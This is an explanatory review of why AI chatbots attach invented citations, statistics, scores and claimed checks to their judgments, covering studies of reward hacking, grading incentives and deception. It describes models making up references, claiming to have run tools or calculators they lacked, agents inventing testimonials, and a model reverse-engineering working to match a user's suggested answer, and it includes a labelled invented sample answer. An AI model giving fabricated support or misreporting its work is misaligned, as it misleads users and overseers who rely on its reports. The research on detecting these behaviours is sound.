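# Invented Statistics and Citations in Support of AI Models' Judgments

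## What counts as invented support for a judgment

A large language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. People ask chatbots that run on these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for judgments as well as facts. They might ask which product to buy or whether a policy works. The chatbots often support their answers with a journal reference, a percentage or a score out of ten. Sometimes this support is invented, as when the cited article does not exist or nobody ever measured the percentage.

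An answer's *verdict* is the factual or evaluative conclusion that the reader is meant to accept. *Fabricated support* is any reference, number, ranking or claimed check that is presented as support for the verdict but has no real source or calculation behind it. Whether support is fabricated is a separate question from whether it persuades anybody. A reader who cannot tell an invented reference from a real one will presumably give both the same weight, so an answer may be persuasive simply because it includes a reference, not because the reference is invented.

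The answer below is a constructed example. No model produced it, and the product, the authors and the journal are made up. The imagined user wants to know which water filter jug to buy.

> I recommend the Alder 200. It removes 97.3% of microplastics from tap water and scores 9.1 out of 10 for value, which makes it the best of the 38 filter jugs on sale in Europe. Hartmann and Oyelaran reach the same conclusion in the *Journal of Domestic Water Research* (2022, volume 14, pages 201–215). I have checked these figures against the manufacturers' test reports.

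| Words in the answer | Role | What would have to exist |
|---|---|---|
| "Buy the Alder 200" | Verdict | Good reasons, whether or not the answer gives them |
| "97.3% of microplastics" | Support | Particle counts before and after filtering, from enough tests to tell 97.3% from 97% |
| "9.1 out of 10 for value" | Support | Criteria, a weight for each, and a calculation that ends in 9.1 |
| "best of the 38" | Support | A list of 38 jugs with a score for each on the same scale |
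| "Hartmann and Oyelaran" | Support | An article by those authors at those pages, which compares jugs and favours this one |
| "I have checked" | Support | The test reports, and a record that the model opened them before answering |

### References

A *fabricated reference* is a citation to a work, court case or web page that does not exist. It rarely looks odd, because each part looks right on its own and only the combination is wrong. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes models combining surnames typical of the field into a team that never wrote together, and pairing a real journal or conference with a title that appears in no index.

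*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 100 invented citations that the detection company GPTZero found in 53 papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Ansari, who did the coding alone, classed 66 as complete inventions and 27 as mixtures of real and invented details. In four, the main fault was a working identifier that led to a different paper. A busy reviewer can easily miss this kind, because clicking the link seems to confirm the citation.

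People also make mistakes in bibliographies, so not every incorrect citation should count as fabricated. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) treats a wrong detail as an ordinary error if the reference still identifies the intended work, and as a fabrication if it identifies a different one.

A *misattributed reference* points to a real source that does not contain the claim the answer cites it for. The mismatch can be large or small. *SemanticCite* (2025) gives the example of a source that puts the effect of exercise on heart disease at "up to 50% in some studies", which the citing sentence presents as a guaranteed 50% reduction. A source can also be real and accurately reported but a poor choice. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) scores accuracy and suitability separately, and includes both an invented claim attributed to an authoritative source and a faithful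 citation of an inappropriate one. Only the invented claim counts as fabricated support here, since the faithful citation is merely weak.

References are the easiest support to test because each one includes the details needed to look it up. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (Ali and Elawady, 2026) orders the checks by difficulty. An examiner first looks the work up in an index such as Crossref or Google Scholar, then compares the authors, year, venue and pages with the index record. The last check is whether the work supports the claim, which requires obtaining the text and reading it. In a small pilot with 100 citations, ten of them to nonexistent works, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all ten and Gemini Flash 3.5 flagged nine, missing one whose title was close to that of a real publication.

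Naboulsi used a language model with web search to check citations. When the search degraded, the model failed to confirm works that do exist, so the fabrication rates from that period are upper bounds.

Checking whether a source supports a claim is much harder, even for strong models. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), researchers changed the page number in a legal citation from 364 to 371. The citing passage quotes a line about reading statements in context, but page 371 discusses competition among casinos in Atlantic City. When GPT-5 checked the citation, it accepted the wrong page and fabricated a confident explanation of why it fit.

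Many answers appeal to research with phrases such as "research shows" but give no reference to look up. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, found such wording in 31.9% of 368,644 chatbot replies and a written-out web address in only 1.33%. Their word-matching overcounts, since a small audit put its precision at about two thirds, but correcting for this would still leave a large gap. A real study may lie behind such a phrase, but the reader has no way to find it. By contrast, the invented court decisions that the lawyers cited in *Mata v. Avianca*, the US case that Biswas and Lin open with, at least had names that somebody could look up.

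### Numbers, scores and rankings

An *invented statistic* is a figure that an answer presents as measured or calculated when nobody measured or calculated it. If the answer names a source, a reader can check the figure against it. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) gives the example of a model that puts Philippine economic growth in 2024 at 6% when the World Bank's published figure is 5.7%. If the answer names no source, as with the 97.3% above, the reader has to search for a measurement that may never have been made, and failing to find one is little evidence that the figure was invented.

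A good deal of what models write is unsupported but has not been shown to be false. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) reports checks on 77,272 claims in memos written by four AI systems. The checks refuted about 1.4% of the claims and left another 7.4% unverified. Some of the unverified claims may well be true, so they should not all be counted as inventions.

*False precision* is a number stated more exactly than any available evidence allows. It can occur with real data. If a laboratory had run three jugs of water through the Alder 200, the results might support only "over 90%", and reporting 97.3% would suggest a far better experiment. Asking for the margin of error is a natural test. When models give their own confidence as a percentage, researchers can also change the scale and see whether the answers change. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that when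 the scale ran from 60 to 100, models' answers still clustered near the top. The models also favoured a few values, which suggests that the percentages are not fine measurements.

It is harder to tell whether a score or ranking with no stated method is invented, because a model can always generate a plausible account of its criteria afterwards. A better test is to write the criteria down first and see whether a second scorer gets the same result. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) gave seven models from different companies the same 1,946 transcripts of company earnings calls, with identical definitions and scales. Agreement between the models' rankings, where 1 means the same order, averaged 0.52 across thirteen measures. It was 0.85 for sentiment (how positive the managers sounded) but only 0.23 for the share of specific words such as names, dates and amounts,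 which was the one measure with an explicit counting rule.

These models at least had a text to score. Agreement between them would have shown that the choice of model mattered less, but not that the scores were right. No one could even run that comparison on a "9.1 for value" with no criteria and no data.

### Claims to have checked

The last sentence of the constructed answer offers a different sort of support by claiming that the model did some work. Such a claim can be checked against the log, which records what the software did. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) searched stored answers for statements that a program had run and returned a result, and flagged 26. Two automated annotators judged these against a written criterion. Two experts then reviewed every case the annotators admitted, including the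 code and its replayed output, and confirmed ten fabrications. The search relied on wording and would have missed other phrasings, so it shows that the behaviour happens but gives little indication of how often.

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested 13 agents, meaning models that can call tools such as a calendar or a weather service. In 0 to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model, the agent reported tool results without having run any tool. This happened largely because the surrounding software let a model write a tool request and a final answer in one go, then ended the run before the tool could start.

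Graders miss invented support when they work without the log. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a research report by the model deepseek-v4-pro that presented a catalogue of 30 passages from one text and 14 from another as a "robustness check". The code contained no such catalogue, only about twenty values that the agent had assigned by hand. An *LLM judge*, a language model that grades the output of other models, gave the report full marks without comparing it with the code.

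### Training, retrieval and the word "hallucination"

In the first stage of training, pretraining, a model learns to predict text. The result is a *base model*, which can continue a bibliography in the correct style without a catalogue of real works to consult. *Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant using example answers, preferences or rewards. Much of post-training uses *preference data*, which records which of two answers a human or an AI grader preferred.

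*Retrieval* means looking up documents before answering, so that the model can cite text in its input. Retrieval helps, but *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that models with real web search results still fabricated 3–13% of their web addresses. Instead of answering, a model can also produce an *abstention*, a statement that it does not know or has no source. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes among models that invent a reference, models that decline to give one, and models that name a real paper but get its details wrong.

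Most of the literature calls all this *hallucination*, a term with at least two meanings. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses it for plausible falsehoods, and notes that it also commonly means output not grounded in the training data or the user's request. The difference matters because whether support is invented depends on where it came from, even if it turns out to be true. If the Alder 200 happened to remove exactly 97.3% of microplastics, a model that guessed that figure would not have hallucinated in the first sense, but it would still have invented the statistic.

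### Error, guess and deception

An invented citation can have a traceable origin. Ansari found that one of the invented NeurIPS citations also appeared word for word in another paper's reference list, so the model may have reproduced a mistake from its training data.

An unsupported guess has no source behind it, and a fair sign of one is that the answer changes from one attempt to the next. Kalai and colleagues asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different dates, although the question asked for an answer only if the model knew it. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong.

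Invented support must meet further conditions to count as deception. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) reserves "lying" for questions to which the model has the true answer and some incentive to give a different one. *AI Deception* (2025) looks for a pattern that recurs across contexts, since a single convenient falsehood could be chance.

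Between guessing and lying there is indifference to the truth, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, propose a way to measure it. For each statement they record *p*, the probability the model assigns to its being true, and *y*, which is 1 if the model's answer asserts the statement and 0 if the answer denies it. Their index is

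BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|,

where r is the correlation between the two. If assertions follow the probabilities, r is near +1 and the index near 0, even when the probabilities are badly wrong, so honest mistakes score low. Systematic lying also scores low, because there r is near −1. An index near 1 means that what the model asserts has little to do with what it rates as true.

A single answer cannot show why the model gave it. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give three possible explanations for the sentence "This supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety". The model may lack the facts and fill the gap, training may have rewarded it for agreeing with the user, or it may be pursuing an aim that the false belief serves, such as keeping the user engaged. Shi and colleagues call all three "deception" because they use the word for any output that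 systematically produces false beliefs, so a headline about deceptive models may not imply intent.

Most of the evidence on fabricated support describes behaviour and does not show intent. Naboulsi explicitly makes no claim of strategic deception. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes agents that sent promotional emails with invented testimonials, endorsements and user numbers, all of which favoured the sender. In dozens to hundreds of hours with each of 16 models, observers had not noticed any case where an agent wrote in its reasoning that it intended to lie and then did so. Before making up one set of figures, an agent wrote only that growth metrics would "demonstrate relevance". The absence of a stated intention to lie is weak evidence that the agents did not mean to deceive, since written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced the answer.

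A model's confessions are no better as evidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) covers a session in which Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 produced accurate tables along with three unsupported claims, one of them a ranked list of likely attacks from reviewers. After the user objected, the model wrote, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine." This statement is more generated text, and it cannot show what led to the earlier claims.

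### True verdicts with false support

Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, reports a model's answer that put the efficacy of mRNA vaccines against symptomatic COVID-19 at about 91%. The figure was roughly right and the answer named the right trial, but the article number it gave led to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. A model can reproduce a correct conclusion that appears in thousands of documents and still fail to give the correct identifier for any of them.

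Invented support can do harm even when the judgment is true, because readers also use support to decide how sure to be. Suppose a reader thinks it 60% likely that the Alder 200 is the best jug, and expects to find a favourable journal study four times as often if that is true as if it is false. Finding a real study then raises the odds from 3:2 to 6:1, or about 86%. If the model would have produced its reference whether or not the jug was the best, the reference is not evidence, and the reader should stay at 60%. A reader who trusts it becomes 26 percentage points too confident, and will probably stop looking for evidence that could have justified the increase.

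Checking one item also gives little evidence about the next. In the Fable 5 session, the invented claims had the same tone as the measured numbers, so a user who had verified the tables would have had good reason to trust the rest.

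## Why models produce references that do not exist

Researchers explain invented references in two main ways. The capability explanation is that the model has no memory of a suitable work and produces a plausible reference instead. The incentive explanation is that training and testing have favoured giving an answer over responding "I don't know". Both can be true of the same reference. If capability is the whole problem, larger models and better search should gradually remove it. If incentives are also to blame, models would keep inventing references wherever their knowledge runs out.

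### Writing a reference one field at a time

A model that answers without retrieval writes a reference the same way it writes any other text, one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every token that could come next, the software picks one, usually a likely one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text.

The constructed answer about filter jugs cites an article by Hartmann and Oyelaran in the *Journal of Domestic Water Research*. A question about evidence makes the start of a citation a likely continuation. The format is easy to reproduce because the training text contains a vast number of bibliographies in the same few styles. The first surname is harder to get right. If the training text mentioned a particular study of filter jugs many times, its authors' names will be the most likely tokens. If it did not, the probability is spread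 over many surnames that appear in writing about water, and the software still picks one.

After "Hartmann and", the most likely continuation is a second surname. Writers very rarely stop there to admit that no such study exists. The title then has to fit the question, the journal has to fit the title, and the year has to be fairly recent. The volume and page numbers can be almost anything of the right length. Each choice is reasonable given the text so far, but no step checks the finished reference against a list of real works.

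The result can come very close to a real publication. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* describes titles that nearly paraphrase a real paper's title, closely enough to seem familiar but not closely enough to match any index record. It also found invalid DOIs in the correct form. (A DOI is the permanent code that identifies an article online.)

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, measured how often models get each field of a reference right. They asked nine open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, for lists of 5, 10 or 15 references on 50 computer science topics. The models could not use search, and they produced 108,000 references. The researchers compared each field with the index OpenAlex, and a separate model with web search rechecked the doubtful cases. Two experts reviewed 200 of the resulting labels and agreed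 with 93% of them. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the strongest of the nine, in lists of 15.

| Field | What the model can fall back on | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Surnames common in the subject | 13.1% |
| Title | Words from the topic, in the usual form of a title | 40.2% |
| Year | A plausible range of recent years | 40.6% |
| Journal or conference | A short list of the usual ones | 38.6% |
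| DOI | The standard form of the code | 53.5% |
| Whole reference | | 8.0% |

If errors in the five fields were independent, only about 0.4% of the references would be correct in all five. The actual figure is 8%, so correct fields tend to occur together, presumably in references to works that the model has memorised whole.

Author names were the least accurate field for all nine models. DOI accuracy varied most between models, and only one model got at least 30% of DOIs right. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports that earlier studies found DOIs the least accurate field, so the order probably depends on the model and on how strictly researchers mark each field.

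Accuracy fell as the lists grew longer. One model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, gave correct titles for 55.2% of references in lists of five but 34.4% in lists of fifteen. The first two references in a list were the most reliable, which suggests that models list the works they remember best first and keep adding references after those run out. Citation style made little difference, with error rates in each field varying by less than four percentage points across eight styles.

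How often a paper has been cited matters much more. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* cites a 2025 study by Niimi in which accuracy rose with the logarithm of a paper's citation count. This means that an increase from 10 citations to 100 improves a model's accuracy about as much as an increase from 100 to 1,000. A widely cited paper appears in many bibliographies, so the model has had many chances to learn its details.

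Chen and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the internal activity of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct whether a field was wrong. They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random wrong field above a random right one, where 0.5 is guessing. Probes scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on the field they were trained for, and between 0.46 and 0.59 on the others. A probe trained to detect wrong authors is therefore little better than guessing at detecting wrong years.

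The researchers then switched off the 224 units (out of about 1.8 million) that best predicted wrong titles, and title accuracy rose from 76.3% to 82.8% on a small sample of topics. Switching off the same number of random units lowered it to 59.9%. Switching off the units that best predicted wrong authors raised author accuracy from 17.5% to 23.7%. More than three quarters of author lists were still wrong, and switching off units cannot give the model names it never learned.

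### Why rare facts defeat a base model

Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model would produce falsehoods even if its training text contained none. Their proof uses the model to judge statements as well as to write them.

Suppose we collect all the plausible statements of some kind and divide them into a set *V* of valid statements and a set *E* of errors. We then make up a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as they occur in the training text, and half are errors drawn at random. The model can sit this test without further training. We count its verdict on a statement as "valid" if it would generate that statement with a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and as "error" otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

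error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

The error rate is how often the model generates a statement from *E*, and the misclassification rate is how often it misclassifies a statement in the test. The factor of two arises because the test is half valid statements and half errors. Each error makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model generates any error it mistakes for a valid statement with a probability above 1/|*E*|, more than twice as much. The term |*V*|/|*E*| is small when there are many more errors than valid statements.

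The last term, δ, is the gap between how often the model generates statements above the threshold and how often those statements appear in the training text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because if the two rates differ, scaling the model's probabilities up or down would improve its predictions.

The formula can imply a high error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A person's birthday is one of 365 dates, and no pattern connects a name to a date. If a birthday never appears in the training text, the model can do no better than chance at telling the true date from a false one, so its misclassification rate is near one half. The bound then puts the error rate near 100%, as long as the training text usually gives dates and rarely includes answers like "I don't know". Spelling, by contrast, follows patterns that recur throughout the text, so a base model rarely gets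 it wrong.

To estimate how many facts, like the missing birthdays, a model has no way to know, Kalai and colleagues use a method from Alan Turing. In a large sample, the share of observations that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. So for arbitrary facts, a base model's hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

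A famous paper appears in thousands of bibliographies and an obscure one in very few, just as some people's birthdays are mentioned far more often than others. However, the theorem about facts seen once assumes that each answer is random and unrelated to the others, and references are more predictable because a paper's topic narrows down its likely journals and authors. The argument therefore explains why obscure works should cause the most errors, but it gives no fabrication rate for them.

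The proof also does not make invention unavoidable. A program that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise says "I don't know" never errs, but its δ is large because it does not imitate its training text. Post-training could in principle move a model toward this behavior, and it does reduce some kinds of error. The second half of Kalai and colleagues' argument is about why post-training has not gone further.

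### Why right-or-wrong grading favours a guess

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. When abstaining earns nothing, a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average. For example, a guess that is 10% likely to be right earns an average of 0.1 points.

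A penalty for errors changes the calculation. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is a threshold between 0 and 1. A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*, so guessing pays only for a model that is more than *t* confident. With *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3. (The 2025 preprint misprints it as 2.)

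| Threshold *t* | Penalty for an error | Average score of a guess 10% likely to be right | Average score of a guess 80% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.0 | −1.0 |

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the argument, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made many fewer errors, yet o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy.

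They also tried a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they disagreed. In all four models, this prevented some wrong answers but also discarded some right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard.

These results show that accuracy scores penalize caution, but not how much such scores have shaped any particular model. Benchmarks of short factual questions also don't require models to produce a bibliography, and a developer might train directly against invented references regardless of what leaderboards reward. Testing whether the incentive explanation holds for references requires separate evidence.

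### Testing the incentive explanation on references

Naboulsi directly tested whether invented citations are a case of *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. Here the goal is an answer backed by real sources, and the stand-in is an answer that looks sourced. A grader who does not look up the references cannot tell the two apart. Naboulsi publicly registered the hypotheses and the analysis before querying any model.

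The study used 900 questions, divided equally among US federal case law, academic literature and medicine. Within each subject there were 100 questions of each of three kinds:

- *Known-real* questions concern well-cited works that a competent model should remember.
- *Obscure-but-real* questions concern works with between 2 and 49 citations, which exist but which a model has probably not memorised.
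- *Unanswerable* questions concern works that do not exist, so any citation offered in reply is invented.

Obscure works should be about as hard for a model to recall as nonexistent ones. Naboulsi predicted that if post-training rewards invention, fabrication would rise most steeply on questions about obscure works, where a real citation exists and the incentive to supply one is strongest.

The first twelve models were checkpoints, or saved versions, from three series: Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), Tülu 3 with 70 billion, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. Each series had a base model and three post-trained checkpoints: one trained on example answers, one also trained on preference data, and the final release. Comparing checkpoints within a series shows what changed during post-training, which comparing unrelated models cannot show.

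Every checkpoint answered each question under four different prompts, giving 43,200 answers with 40,840 citations. Software looked up the citations in five indexes, and an LLM judge with web search examined those that the indexes did not confirm. An answer counted as fabricated if at least one of its citations was invented, and as honest if it had no citations.

The estimated share of fabricated answers to the obscure-but-real questions rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for the final releases. The share rose about as steeply for the other two kinds of question, so the main prediction failed. The odds of fabrication grew only 9% faster per training stage on obscure questions than on known ones, and the 95% confidence interval, from 2% slower to 21% faster, included no difference.

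Such a null result can mean that a study was too small. Naboulsi had planned for 23 checkpoints, and with twelve the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size he or she was looking for. Adding three more checkpoints (Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 72B) raised this to 83%. The difference between obscure and known questions was again not significant, and it was now slightly in the opposite direction. The overall rise on obscure questions remained large, from 8.1% to 44.8%.

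Rewards alone also don't easily explain the rise in fabrication, because most of it came before any grader had chosen between answers. After training on example answers alone, the odds of fabrication were already about ten times those of the base models. They rose to about seventeen times the base models' odds after preference training, and the final stage added nothing. A model trained on examples full of references may learn that a good answer has references in it, whether or not it knows any suitable ones.

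The low starting point of 4.8% does not show that base models are more careful, because a model that rarely cites will rarely invent a citation. Only 5.3% of answers from the OLMo 2 base model contained any citation, compared with 76.3% for the final release.

### What happens when the user asks for citations

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) raises the question of whether models invent references because users ask for them or would do so anyway. Naboulsi's second experiment is relevant because it kept each model fixed and changed only the prompt. One prompt was the question alone, and another added a request for at least two academic citations in a standard format.

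| Models | Bare question | Citations requested | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models, original twelve checkpoints | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| Post-trained models, original twelve checkpoints | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |
| Base models, all fifteen checkpoints | 11.9% | 10.1% | −1.8 |
| Post-trained models, all fifteen checkpoints | 35.2% | 74.9% | +39.8 |

About a third of the post-trained models' answers contained an invented citation even when the prompt did not request one, although the questions were about published works and so invited references to some extent. Requesting a citation doubled the rate. On the original twelve checkpoints, the change for post-trained models exceeded the change for base models by 47.8 percentage points, and the gap was large in all three subjects. On fifteen checkpoints, the difference was 41.5 points.

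The fall among base models is less meaningful because the three original base models mostly stopped citing when asked for citations. The Qwen2.5 base model instead rose from 47.8% to 71.7%, much like a post-trained model. Naboulsi could not explain this. Developers do not always describe what went into a base model, so models with that label may have been trained in quite different ways.

A request for citations also tends to produce a longer answer, which has more room for mistakes. A third prompt controlled for length by asking for at least three detailed paragraphs without mentioning sources. Post-trained models' fabrication rate was 28.4 percentage points lower under this prompt than under the request for citations.

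That figure includes a correction. The registered plan was to accept every citation that the software had matched to an index record, but 8 of the 20 that Naboulsi checked by hand were invented. The judge then re-examined 6,852 of the matched citations. Without this correction the gap is 12.6 points, still well above the 5-point threshold that Naboulsi had set in advance for a real effect. The request for sources therefore matters beyond its effect on length, though the size of that extra effect is uncertain.

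Part of the effect arises because an answer with more references has more chances to include an invented one. If each reference has an independent 30% chance of being invented, an answer with two references has a 51% chance of containing at least one invention. When Naboulsi adjusted the fifteen-checkpoint results for the number of citations, the odds ratio comparing the effect of the request on post-trained and base models fell from 6.75 to 2.28, where 1 would mean no difference. Much of the effect therefore comes from citing more often. However, the adjustment cannot cleanly separate this part from the rest, because the request causes the extra citations.

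Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, found a similar tendency in commercial systems. They generated 36 academic-style documents with Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot, and checked the references automatically. Documents written under stricter citation requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references, while those written without such requirements more often made unsupported claims about concepts. A user who stops asking for references may therefore get fewer invented ones, but the claims may be no better supported. Thirty-six documents are too few to compare the four systems precisely.

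### Would a grader reward the invention?

The incentive explanation also requires a grader who would prefer the answers with invented references. In a fourth experiment, Naboulsi tested whether such a grader could plausibly exist by training a simple preference model on 14,400 answers from the Tülu series. The model used only four surface features: the number of citations, their formatting, and how plausible the author names and the journals looked. It had no information about whether any citation was real. On 3,600 pairs of answers from the OLMo series, which it had not seen in training, it ranked the post-trained answer above the base model's 85.8% of the time.

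This preference was almost entirely for more citations. It dropped to 51.6% among pairs with equal numbers of citations, and 856 of those 904 pairs were ties. The experiment shows that a grader who only counts references would favour the models that invent more of them. It does not show that the companies' own graders behaved this way, or that realistic-looking details would fool them.

The remaining experiment tested for signs of fabrication inside the post-trained Tülu model with 8 billion parameters. A probe trained to separate true from false general statements did so with an AUC of 0.95, but scored only 0.43 at separating real from invented citations, no better than chance. A probe trained on citations scored 0.89 on citations from new questions. A separate measure of each question's difficulty scored close to chance, so this probe was not just detecting hard questions.

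The model's activity therefore differs between real and invented citations. The difference might reflect only how familiar a string of names is, so it does not show that the model can identify which citations it has invented. A probe can also find such a pattern even if the model does not use it when writing. Naboulsi ran this test on a compressed copy of the model because the full version did not fit in the available graphics card's memory. Naboulsi also did not test the 70-billion-parameter model named in the plan.

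### Capability, incentive or obedience

Naboulsi answers "possibly, but not proven" to the question of whether invented citations are reward hacking. That seems right, mainly because instruction-following can explain the same results. Post-training teaches a model to do what users ask. If a user asks for two references and the model remembers none, it can comply only by inventing them. This can happen even if no grader ever preferred a fake reference.

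The results from the fourth prompt fit this reading. When models were told that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, 31.9% of answers contained at least one citation, compared with 67.7% for the bare question. Instructions evidently moved the citation rate in both directions, although the effect of this prompt varied considerably between checkpoints.

The percentages are rough. In a hand check, 48 of the 60 citations that the judge had flagged as fabricated were fabricated, and the judge caught 78% of the fabrications in the sample. Naboulsi alone did the hand-labelling. The differences between prompts are more reliable than any single rate because they hold with and without the correction. But they come from open-weight models of 8 to 72 billion parameters, and the study includes none of the leading commercial models.

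Chen and colleagues had the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B fill in the same form for each reference, so that neither could avoid citing. In lists of fifteen, 2.3% of the base model's references and 3.1% of the tuned model's were correct as a whole, so post-training had barely changed what the model could recall. Together with Naboulsi's results, this suggests that post-training makes a model much more likely to attempt a reference but little better or worse at getting it right. The evidence is thin because the comparison covers only one pair of models, and the only Qwen base model Naboulsi tested was also the base model that behaved like a post-trained one.

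Naboulsi notes that settling the matter would require changing the reward during training. *TruthRL* (2025) does this for ordinary factual questions, comparing two reward schemes in a method that generates several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Under the right-or-wrong scheme, a wrong answer and an abstention both score −1, so training does not favor abstaining over answering wrongly, and an occasional lucky guess scores higher than either. Abstention soon fell to nearly zero. Under the other scheme, an abstention scores 0, and the model continued to abstain at a meaningful rate.

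*KARL* (2026) also found that right-or-wrong rewards eliminated abstention and led to many hallucinations. It found the opposite failure with fixed three-way rewards, which made a model abstain so much early in training that it stopped learning.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that rewarding a small Qwen model for saying "I don't know" cut its wrong answers on multiple-choice medical questions from 32.5% to 10.3%. The same method failed on open-ended questions because the model said "I don't know" too rarely for training to reinforce it. Writing a reference is more like answering an open-ended question than a multiple-choice one, so a better reward might not be enough by itself.

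These experiments make the incentive explanation more credible, since they show that rewards can cause or prevent guessing. They do not show that rewards led existing models to invent references, and learning from example answers seems to have been the main cause in those models. Missing knowledge is part of any explanation, because a model that remembered every work would not need to invent one. Search can supply some of that knowledge, but Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing useful.

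## How numbers, scores and rankings get attached to a verdict

Someone who had compared 38 filter jugs would score each one and then recommend the jug with the highest score. In the constructed answer about the Alder 200, the recommendation comes first. After "I recommend the Alder 200", a value score of 9.1 is a likely continuation and 4.2 is not, because reviewers rarely recommend products they score badly. The 9.1 is therefore no reason to believe the recommendation, since a different jug would probably have got the same score if the answer had opened by recommending it.

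The order of the words doesn't prove that the model reached its verdict first, though. It may have compared the jugs in reasoning that the user never sees, then put its conclusion at the top, as a good report does. To find out whether a number was fitted to a verdict, researchers have to examine the model's internal activity, or change the verdict and see whether the number changes with it.

### Working backwards from an answer

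Anthropic's researchers did both with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, and *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) plainly describes the results. In one test, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5. The user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The correct answer is about 3.78, since the cosine is about 0.755 (in radians).

The model could not calculate the cosine of such a large number directly. Instead it started from the user's 4 and the 5 that it was about to multiply by, and worked out what the cosine would have to be:

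4 ÷ 5 = 0.8.

In its written working, the model gave the cosine as 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4, the user's answer. This looks like an independent check, but the model had worked backwards from that answer to get the 0.8.

The researchers tested this reading in two ways. They suppressed the internal activity that represented the 4, the 5 and the division, and the model became less likely to write 0.8. They also changed the answer the user suggested, and the model changed its working to arrive at the new one. When asked for the square root of 0.64, which it could calculate, the model reached the correct result whatever the user suggested. That result is also 0.8, so the model can calculate a figure in one answer and make up the same figure in another.

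When the user did not suggest an answer to the cosine problem, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have. The researchers found no sign of calculation and concluded that the model was probably guessing. Their method captures only part of what a model computes, so they could have missed a calculation. They also chose problems where they expected this behaviour, so the experiment shows that it happens but not how often.

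Even when a model gives a correct number, its account of how it got that number can be false. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1, but internally one process had estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. The list of criteria a model gives after scoring a product may be just as inaccurate.

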